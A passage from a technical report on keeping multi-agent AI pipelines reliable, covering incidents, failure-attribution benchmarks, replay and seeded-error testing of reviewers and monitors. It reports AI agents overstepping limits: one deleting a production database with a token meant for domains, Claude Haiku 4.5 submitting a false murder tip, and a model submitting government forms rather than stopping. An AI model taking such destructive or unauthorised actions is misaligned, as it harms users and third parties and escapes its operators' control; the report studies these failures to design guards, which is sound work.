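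Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), differs from Crane's on whether customers could have limited the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token, which Crane had created to manage web domains, could delete production data.

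They also differ on the backups. Crane reported that the backups had disappeared with the database, leaving only a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data. The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and rental firms were meeting customers whose bookings they could not see. A rollback plan therefore needs a known recovery time as well as a saved copy.

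No person could have responded to an alert within nine seconds. A token limited to managing domains would have blocked the request. A delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. Crane also wants destructive requests to need a confirmation that an agent cannot give, such as a reply by text message. This would also have worked, but unlike a delay, it would break automated scripts that, as Abdelwahab notes, rely on requests running immediately.

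Monitoring software could have helped one step earlier by holding any request that used a credential not issued for the current task. It would have stopped this request without having to judge whether the deletion was sensible.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), so detecting and reporting it took 81 days. They later found the tip in the site's records, marked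 as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In this case, the police site's handling of spam, rather than any control on the agent, limited the impact.

An anomaly detector might well have missed the tip, because the task was to do things on random websites and filling in a form was normal behaviour for these runs. A fixed rule would have been more reliable. Under such a rule, the agent may complete a form, but the browser blocks the final submission unless the site is on a list of test sites. The browser has to enforce the rule because telling the model to stop may not be enough. Fortune describes a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

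Once the form was sent, it was too late to prevent the tip, but there was still time to limit the harm. A nightly search of the traces for forms sent to outside websites could have found it by the next morning, and Anthropic could have told the police that day. If the tip had reached a detective, the detective would then have wasted a morning on a false lead instead of up to 81 days.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a stronger control than monitoring because it works even when nobody notices a problem, but tests on copies of websites may be less realistic.

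### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Automated systems caused fast, expensive failures long before language models. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, new orders activated an old, defective function on the eighth. While processing 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

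From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and an error in the old function. Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began. But the company had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A rule that kept the router offline until someone had explained the error could have prevented the whole loss.

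After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit was also not connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so only an automatic limit could have acted in time. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns like this for some strategies.

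The SEC also notes that Knight lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had registered the 212 orders as complete, but that information never reached the router. An agent pipeline can use the same comparison. If one request to the report pipeline normally leads to one published report and a few emails, the software should stop a run that tries to send hundreds.

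Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders to the market. A standing instruction to disconnect the system first and investigate afterwards, with someone on duty who had the authority to act on it, could have reduced the loss even after every earlier control had failed.

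## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

Once a team has stopped a faulty pipeline, it has to find out what to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the component and step responsible for a failed run. The wrong figure in the report pipeline is an easy case, because the chain is short and only the researcher had the filing. Long runs are much harder. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled failed runs that averaged 33 steps, and each expert took about 31 minutes per run. A team with dozens of failures a day would want a model to do this work, but on long traces even recent models identify the wrong step more often than the right one.

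### What makes a step decisive

An attribution method receives the trace of a failed run, in which one component acts at each step. It has to return the decisive step and the component that took it. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would rescue the run:

decisive step = min { t : correcting the action at step t makes the run succeed }

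Chen and colleagues, whose trace format appeared earlier, use a different rule in TraceElephant, the benchmark they built from those traces:

decisive step = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

The two rules treat later checks differently. Under the second, if a component is supposed to catch an error, the run counts as recoverable until that component misses it. So when one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier.

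In the report pipeline, the first rule assigns the failure to the researcher's step, because replacing 460 with 420 there would have made everything after it correct. The second rule gives the same result if the reviewer cannot open the filing, since nobody later in the chain could reasonably have caught the error. If the team gives the reviewer the filing and tells it to check every figure, but it still approves the draft, the second rule assigns the failure to the reviewer, while the first still assigns it to the researcher.

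*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) applies a stricter test to customer-service agents. The test is to find the first database change after which even perfect actions could no longer produce the right result. In the report pipeline, that would be publication, because anyone could still correct the table before then.

| Definition of the decisive step | Reviewer without the filing | Reviewer told to check the filing |
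|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction rescues the run | The researcher copies 460 | The researcher copies 460 |
| Step after which the system can no longer recover, given each component's job | The researcher copies 460 | The reviewer approves the draft |
| First action that even perfect later work could not make good | Publication | Publication |

Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures and found that only 66 (11%) contained a step that ruled out success. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing. The labels for these runs place the decisive step where the agent gave up, usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time on three sets of runs.

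Such conventions can make a model look worse at attribution than it is. On one set of runs, Mistral-Small-24B agreed with the labels 41% of the time. When told that a run of this kind fails where the agent gives up, it agreed 85% of the time. A team should write down its definition before it compares tools or counts failures by agent. It can also record two steps for one failure, because the pipeline probably needs separate fixes to the researcher's reading and the reviewer's check.

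### Progress on Who&When

Much of the research on automatic attribution builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. On the longer traces, the benchmark's own best result for steps was 8.8%, according to Naagarajan and Streif, while always choosing the last step would have scored 12%.

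In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five newer closed models on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short traces: right agent | Short traces: right step | Long traces: right agent | Long traces: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
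| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

Every percentage in these results corresponds to a whole number of traces out of either 63 short ones or 28 long ones. Those totals are about half of each part of Who&When, which is consistent with the study using the other half for training. The best score on long traces is therefore 11 out of 28, and the worst is 7 out of 28.

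Samples of this size can show large changes but cannot rank the models. On long traces, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single run. The 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 64% for 33 correct out of 63 short traces, and about 24% to 58% for 11 out of 28 long ones. The lower ends are well above the original study's 25.5% on short traces and 8.8% on long ones. Models have almost certainly improved at this task, though some may also have seen the benchmark in training, as it has been public since 2025.

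### What probes find inside smaller models

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether smaller models' activations, the numbers computed inside the network, contain more information about the failing step than the models' answers do. They ran each trace through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and saved the activations at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to separate failing steps from the rest. On a new trace, the probe scores each step and picks the one with the highest score.

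The probes found the right step in 37–48% of short traces and 18–29% of long ones. Prompting the same models directly, using the best of three methods for each, found it in 11–24% of short traces and 4–18% of long ones. For Qwen 7B on short traces, accuracy rose from 14% with prompting to 48% with probes, close to that of the much larger closed models.

The paper calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The activations clearly contain usable information, but "knows" overstates the evidence. Only the probe was trained on labelled failures, so some of the gap may come from it learning what labelled steps in this benchmark look like. A fairer comparison would also train the model to give written answers using the same labels.

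A second experiment also supports the claim. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use, tended to focus on the failing step, and others had the most influence on the answer. Zheng and colleagues passed the first group's selection of text to the second while the model was answering, a technique they call grafting. On short traces, this raised Qwen 0.5B's step accuracy from 24% to 38%. The method still needs labelled examples to choose the heads. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a closed model cannot use it.

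### TraceElephant and the value of full traces

Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received. TraceElephant records both, for 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system. Three annotators with experience building such systems labelled the component and step responsible for the failures. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then reviewed the uncertain cases together until they agreed. Even people with a written definition and the whole trace can therefore disagree at first about which step was responsible, and a model's score against one final label partly reflects that difficulty.

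Chen and colleagues tested how much the extra records help. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was an agent that could look up any step of the trace and had the task's correct answer or test result.

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (the system's design, prompts and tools) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

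Removing the inputs, such as the page that listed both 420 and 460, reduced accuracy more than removing the metadata. Step accuracy with full traces fell from 30% to 26% without the correct answer. Working without the answer is closer to everyday conditions, since a team often knows that a customer complained before it knows what the right result was.

Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed group of agents. The model found the right step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run, but 52% of those that began in the last third. An early mistake, such as a badly divided task, may have no visible effect until much later.

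Using a single agent did not make attribution easier. For SWE-Agent, which works alone on software issues, Chen and colleagues attributed failures to functions such as planning and tool use instead of to separate agents. GPT-4o found the right step in 30% of SWE-Agent's 44 failures, compared with 31% for each of the multi-agent systems. Merging agents may reduce failures, but the remaining ones probably won't be much easier to trace. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the comparisons within this study are more useful than the absolute scores.

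### Planted errors and the clues they leave

Human labels are slow to make and open to dispute. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from July 2026, starts instead with runs that succeeded. Its software replays a run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), a paper on attribution methods, the researchers kept only the errors that turned success into failure. They therefore know where each failure began. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks and covers 18 kinds of error.

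However, injected errors can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that uses only one step's reasoning at a time. It found the injected error in all 311 cases from ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95% of cases from another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, given the whole trace, found only 59% of the ALFAgent errors. A high score on these runs therefore doesn't prove that a model compared the suspect step with the rest of the run.

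Another, more obvious flaw in ALFAgent's traces is that the recorded reasoning stops after the injected error, so always picking the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

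Attribution results can be quite different on natural failures than on injected ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier found the right step in 66% of injected failures but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found it in 48% of injected failures and 55% of natural ones. Training on injected failures can still be useful. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model partly on them, which beat larger commercial models of the time on Who&When. But a team choosing an attribution tool should test it on natural failures from its own pipeline. For long coding runs, *LongRCA Bench* offers 1,140 natural failures.

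### Replaying a run with one step changed

A trace can show that the researcher saw both 420 and 460 and picked the wrong one, but the trace alone cannot show that this choice made the report wrong. In a pipeline this simple, that inference is safe. In longer runs, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026), someone who only reads the transcript cannot tell a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. They ask researchers who attribute an agent's failure to an earlier event to change that event and run the agent again, or to use a method already validated in this way.

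Counterfactual replay does this in five steps:

1. Restore everything to its state just before the suspect step, including the conversation, files and databases.
2. Replace the action with a correct one, or let the same model decide again from the same input, which is called resampling.
3. Run the rest of the pipeline to the end, many times, because the agents may act differently each time.
4. Run it equally often from the same point with the original action, as a control.
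5. Compare how often the two sets of runs succeed.

Suppose the team changes the researcher's 460 to 420 and gets 19 correct reports in 20 runs, compared with 1 in 20 when it leaves the figure alone. The figure clearly mattered, and resampling helps show why the researcher chose it. If a fresh attempt gives 420 in 14 of 20 runs, the original choice was partly bad luck, and a second extraction at the gate might catch most such errors. If it gives 460 in 19 of 20, something in the instructions or the layout of the filing is misleading the model, and the team should fix that first. Twenty runs give only a rough answer, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 85%.

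The control keeps a lucky rerun from being mistaken for a repair. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reran agents from a random step with their original action, and they succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen failures that tended to recur.

### Why replay can mislead

Resampling an early step also reruns every later step. If the team resamples the orchestrator's harmless opening message, the researcher runs again and may now pick 420, which would make the opening message look like a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by testing each step and choosing the latest one at which resampling still changes the result by more than chance would explain. In the report pipeline, resampling the analyst or a reviewer without the filing changes nothing, because they have only the 460, so this rule selects the researcher. If the reviewer does have the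 filing, resampling its check may correct the report, and the rule would select the reviewer, as the TraceElephant definition does.

Restoring the earlier state exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools fail at random and restored five copies of each. The copies always behaved like one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical but did not include the position of the random-number generator that decided when tools failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

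Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed this mistake. Checking only the final result would not have revealed it either, because the simple program replacing the agent retried failed tools until it finished the task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run. Their experiment used no language model, so it does not show how often such differences would change an attribution in practice.

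The model itself adds more randomness. Shah notes that hosted models can return different outputs for the same input even on their least random setting, while a model run locally with a fixed seed can reproduce its output exactly. A provider may also withdraw the model version that failed, and a replay with its successor then tests a different pipeline.

Xia and colleagues think this instability counts against replay, since changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. In their method, a model reads the trace and predicts what a correction would have done, without running it. This takes less compute than a rerun but does not remove the uncertainty they describe. Repeated runs at least show how large that uncertainty is. For an expensive failure, a replay with controls is stronger evidence than a model's prediction.

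### What replay costs

One report takes 30 model calls and costs about $1. A rerun from a random step repeats about half of those calls on average. Resampling all 30 steps 20 times each would take:

30 steps × 20 runs × 15.5 calls = 9,300 calls

That costs as much as producing 310 reports, or about $310. If a model first narrows the search to three suspect steps spread over the run, 20 corrected runs and 20 controls for each step cost about $62 in total. A team might pay that after a serious error, but not for each of the 50 wrong reports on a bad day. It could instead replay a sample of those and look for a common cause.

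Chen and colleagues used a version that needs less computation. A model proposed up to three suspects, the software changed the input at each suspected step, and the agents continued for only three more steps. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. This method tests whether the immediate behaviour improves, but not whether the whole run would have succeeded.

Replay also needs tools that are safe to use twice. A rerun of the report pipeline must not publish another report or email clients again, so the team needs a test copy of every system its agents can change.

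### Judging a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis use replay to score models on diagnosing failures. They gave 13 recent models the traces of 62 failures by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. For each failure, the model chose one step and a replacement action. The original agent then continued from that action five times, and the score was the agent's success rate minus that of the control.

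Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it the least, by 32. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15 points at that setting. The study suggests that recent models can often find a useful repair, but it does not show which model is best. The failures came from small models and tended to recur, so they may not resemble those of a stronger agent.

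In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but the run ended with the email missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five runs, compared with one in the control. Three models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order. The agent then succeeded in three of five runs for two of these models and in one of five for the third, which had picked a different order. No control run from that step succeeded. One model changed a refund at step 42, after which no run succeeded, compared with three in the control.

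If only one step could count as correct, either step 34 or step 43 would have been marked wrong, although both repairs helped. Scoring by whether a repair helps suits a team that wants to know what would have saved the run, but it is less suited to preventing a repeat. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting the refund repairs that run, but the agent may skip the document again on the next one.

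Canale and Soulis also found that a model can be better at explaining failures than at preventing them. They had some of the models watch the same runs live, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed finished failures but by only 31 when it watched live, often because it intervened too early. Two other models had similar scores in both roles, and for a fourth the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A team should therefore choose a live monitor by testing it on live runs, not by the quality of its explanations.

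### Failures with no single cause

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose the reviewer has the filing, and the report is wrong only if the researcher picks 460 and the reviewer misses it. Suppose also that either step, if rerun, would go wrong again 30% of the time. If the team leaves both steps as they were in the failed run, the chance of a wrong report is 100%. Rerunning one step lowers it to 30%, and rerunning both lowers it to 9%.

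Tested separately, each step appears to account for 70 points, which adds up to 140 although there are only 91 to explain. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging a step's effect over every order in which the team could rerun the steps. Rerunning the researcher first removes 70 points, and rerunning it second removes 21:

researcher's share = (70 + 21) ÷ 2 = 45.5 points

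The reviewer's share is the same, and the two add up to 91 points. Shah tested the method on an artificial system with this structure and got shares of 44 and 45 points. He has validated it only on artificial systems where he had planted the causes of failure. With 30 steps there are over a billion combinations to rerun, so he estimates the shares from a random sample of orders.

Other failures contain several mistakes, each enough to spoil the result. If the researcher copies 460 and the writer also names the wrong year, correcting only one mistake leaves the report wrong, so no step meets the first definition in the table. Canale and Soulis report that 5 of the 62 failures were ones that none of the 13 models could repair, and such combinations may be one reason. Multiple errors are common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of 143 traces in the TRAIL benchmark contained more than one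 marked error.

Reasonable people can also disagree about what the agents should have done. Three experts in the study by In and colleagues separately judged every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16%, two blamed 28% and only one blamed 56%. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. Some of this disagreement probably comes from ordinary error or from a loose question, since the experts could mark any number of steps and had no shared rule for choosing one. But there is enough disagreement to make a single confident answer doubtful.

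In and colleagues recommend collecting several attributions, preferably from models made by different developers, and ranking each step by how many attributions name it. In their tests, rankings from a mix of models matched the experts' ranking better than rankings from repeated answers by one model. Models may agree because they share blind spots, so the ranking is best used to decide which steps a person reads first.

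Sometimes the cause is the pipeline's design rather than any one step. The report pipeline's designer gave the reviewer no filing, and the trace of a failed run shows every component doing its assigned job after the first mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame. A team can often answer a coarser question more reliably, such as whether a coding run failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested this question and found that people agreed with a kappa of 0.93, while the best automatic judge, which could run the code itself, reached 0.83.

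### Naming responsible people in advance

After a failure, someone often has to act before anyone knows the cause. Readers of the incorrect report need a correction whether the fault was the researcher's, the reviewer's or the designer's. The organisation can decide beforehand who will issue the correction, who may stop the pipeline and who will decide when it restarts. These decisions depend on people's roles and authority, so the organisation can make them without better attribution methods.

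Each handoff between agents needs an owner, as does each agent, because many failures arise between components. In the report pipeline, if one person owned the researcher agent and another owned the reviewer agent, neither might think it their job to ask whether the reviewer needs the filing. One person with the power to change the pipeline should also be responsible for the published report as a whole.

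Attribution can then help the owner choose a repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing a model's proposed attribution separately from the one a person signs. Minor failures can keep a tentative automatic label, which is useful for spotting patterns across many runs. For a serious failure, the owner should read the suspect steps and, if the cause is still unclear, order a replay. If the replay doesn't settle the cause, the owner can still give the reviewer the filing.

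## Testing whether the review and monitoring work

When reviewers send back few reports, it can mean that the agents are doing good work or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Suppose reviewers send back 10 of the report pipeline's 1,000 reports in a day. If 12 reports were wrong, the reviewers caught most of them, but if 100 were wrong, they missed 90. The number sent back is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the team has to test reviewers on known errors or carefully check some of the work they approved.

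### Choosing seeded errors

A team can estimate its reviewers' escape rate, the share of errors they miss, by planting known errors in the work. If reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors, the estimated escape rate is 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 52% to 71%, so catching 70 of 100 the next month would be weak evidence of improvement. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 67%.

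The interval accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of seeded errors, and the result applies only to errors like them. The large changes in the Snowball experiment, for example, are weak evidence about a small error like the 460.

Errors that the pipeline has really made are a good starting point for tests, but a team knows only about the ones that someone found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested reviewing agents on 40 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities at one organisation. The organisation had learned of the vulnerabilities from hired testers, its own engineers and outside researchers who were rewarded for reporting them. Each group tends to find certain kinds of vulnerability, and the test set omits any that all three missed. A team should therefore also seed errors from its list of likely failures, including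 ones that nobody has reported.

The seeds should include swapped values as well as altered numbers. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which a model reviewed data from ten documents after researchers had deliberately added errors. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells where the researchers had swapped two columns or swapped rows, and it cited page numbers to support the wrong values. In the report pipeline, a similar seed would swap this year's revenue with last year's.

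Seeded errors measure misses but not false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The team should also include some reports it has carefully confirmed to be correct and count how many of them reviewers reject.

### Hiding the seeds and keeping them out of live results

Reviewers can know that the team seeds errors, as long as they don't know when or where. The seeded errors should arrive at irregular times, through the normal queue and in the normal format. The attribution benchmarks showed that injected errors can be easy to recognise, so model judges need the same precautions.

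The safest way to plant an error is to put it in a copy of a report and hold back the original. The publishing software should keep a list of seeded copies and block them even if a reviewer approves them, and it should publish nothing when it cannot read the list. The original still needs a normal review afterwards, because a reviewer who spotted the planted error may have stopped looking for others. The team also has to keep seeded copies out of its error statistics, training data and any shared notes that agents read.

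Seeding takes up reviewers' time. Thirty seeded reports a day, at ten minutes each, would take five hours.

Reid and colleagues also recommend replaying near misses and other past cases. The team first gives reviewers enough time and resources to establish the right answer, then measures what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference shows how many errors they miss because of that workload.

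### False threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports have used this method for decades. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. When a security officer flags a bag, the system immediately shows whether the software added the threat. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. The added images also give officers practice and make threats appear more often, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

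Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 false threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 false threats per officer in the first half-year and 324 in the last. The number rose because most officers later had high scores and differed less.

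A reviewer who checks 30 reports a day, 3% of them seeded, sees about one seed a day. Collecting 100 results for that reviewer would take more than five months. Most teams will therefore learn more from results pooled across reviewers, and should not judge individuals on a few seeds.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests. The odds of finding it were about 1.5 times as high for an officer whose score on false threats was one standard deviation higher. The scores therefore help identify better officers but overstate how many real threats officers will find, because officers found a larger share of the false threats than of the real items in the covert tests.

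Scores on the false threats rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. A team that keeps reusing its seeds will have the same problem.

False threats can also look artificial, as when a bomb lies at an odd angle beside a neatly aligned laptop and belt. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 officers inspect a sample of such images. They estimated that removing the badly aligned threats would raise the share of threats officers missed only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 points. This suggests that the report team should focus more on putting seeds in long, cluttered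 filings as well as short ones than on making each seed look perfect.

Buser and colleagues still recommend covert tests because they cover manual searches as well as X-ray images. The report team can run a similar test by putting an altered filing into a test copy of the pipeline and seeing whether any gate or reviewer catches it.

### Estimating errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately on the same reports can provide an estimate without seeded errors. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 errors. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is:

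40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so they missed an estimated 10. Ecologists count animals in a similar way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in software inspection back to 1992. The Chapman formula, a version designed for small counts, gives almost the same total here, (41 × 31 ÷ 21) − 1, or about 59.5.

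The calculation assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no easier than average for the other to find. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low. For example, if neither reviewer can open the filing, both may miss every figure that the researcher copied wrongly, and the counts would then be the same whether there were ten such errors or a hundred.

Song's experiment with model reviewers shows how far off the estimate can be. Claude found 56 of the 150 seeded errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. From those counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, which would mean the two models missed about 17, but they missed 65.

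Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that the estimate is still useful as a minimum if the reviewers' finds are positively related. In the example with 60 errors, the two reviewers missed at least 10. The same counts show that a third reviewer, if all three are interchangeable, will find at most 15 new errors on average, half the 30 errors that only one reviewer found.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer specialises in figures and the other in wording, they will have few finds in common even if they miss very little. False alarms also raise the estimate, because the other reviewer is unlikely to report the same ones. If 6 of the second reviewer's 30 finds were not real errors, the estimate should be 48 instead of 60. The team should therefore confirm every find before calculating the estimate.

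*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

Adding a different kind of evidence can help more than adding another source of the same kind. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to actions missing from agents' logs. When he compared two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. When he compared the combined logs with the final state of the system, it did so in 269. He excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. When the method failed, its output gave no warning. For the report pipeline, this suggests pairing a reviewer who reads the draft with one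 who recalculates the figures from the filing.

To estimate the misses without assumptions about the reviewers, the team has to check a random sample of the reports they approved. If it checks 200 of the day's 990 approved reports against the filings and finds 4 wrong, it can estimate that about 20 of the 990 are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 50. At ten minutes a report, the check takes about 33 hours, so the team might do it once a quarter and use seeded errors in between.

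### When a test finds no failures

A pipeline that completes 300 independent test runs without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, which would mean ten bad reports a day if it produces 1,000. At that failure rate, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After n clean runs, the 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

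The runs have to be independent and the check has to be accurate. Running 30 filings ten times each provides less evidence than running 300 different filings once. If the reviewers catch only 62% of errors, finding no errors in 300 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1.6%.

When tests find failures, the kinds that appeared only once help to estimate how many kinds remain undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of defects seen once by the number of times people used the system. If six kinds of failure each occur only once in 300 runs, the estimated chance that the next run fails in a new way is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was slightly too high on average, so it is a cautious guide to whether to continue testing.

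### Testing the whole pipeline

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The finance agent might pass every test of answering staff correctly, and the researcher might pass every test of finding the right figure. But only a test of both agents together could show the researcher getting a confidential figure through the finance agent. Other failures develop only over many rounds, as in the AI Village's search for the contact list.

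A system-level test connects the real agents to test copies of outside systems. The agents have the same models, prompts, permissions and shared files that they will have in production. The team runs a set of filings normally, then runs the same filings with a deliberate fault at one handoff. Each version needs several repeats.

| Fault | Good response | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| The table arrives without the labels of the source lines | A gate rejects it | The analyst calculates the change anyway |
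| Last quarter's table arrives | A gate notices the date and stops the run | The report presents old figures as new |
| The researcher does not reply | The pipeline tries again, then alerts a person | The writer makes up a figure |
| Two tools return different revenue figures | The run pauses for a check | The researcher picks one and does not record the conflict |

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests of this kind on 100 tasks, with three models and three workflow layouts. About 80% of the 15,882 faults that reached their target ended in task failure. Some of these runs produced the right answer but failed because the evidence for it was missing.

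Among failures with complete records, 21% were silent, meaning that no component rejected the message or stopped the run when the fault occurred. The share was 76% when messages arrived with part of their content missing, and zero when the final handoff lost the whole message. A team should therefore test incomplete messages as well as lost ones.

The layout also affected the results. Runs with faults succeeded about 3% of the time in a simple chain or a hierarchy, but 53% when the worker's evidence also went directly to the agent making the final decision. Almost all of the benefit came when the fault occurred at the last handoff, which left the direct route intact. Zhou and colleagues found that a backup route like this fails if the same fault affects both routes. In the report pipeline, sending the filing directly to the reviewer would protect against a bad table but not a badly scanned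 filing.

Fault tests can also show whether monitors and investigators notice the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the trace, so a team can compare faulty and normal runs. The team should hide those marks from any monitor it is testing. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 runs of five agent systems for testing diagnosis methods, with ten types of fault and a fault-free control.

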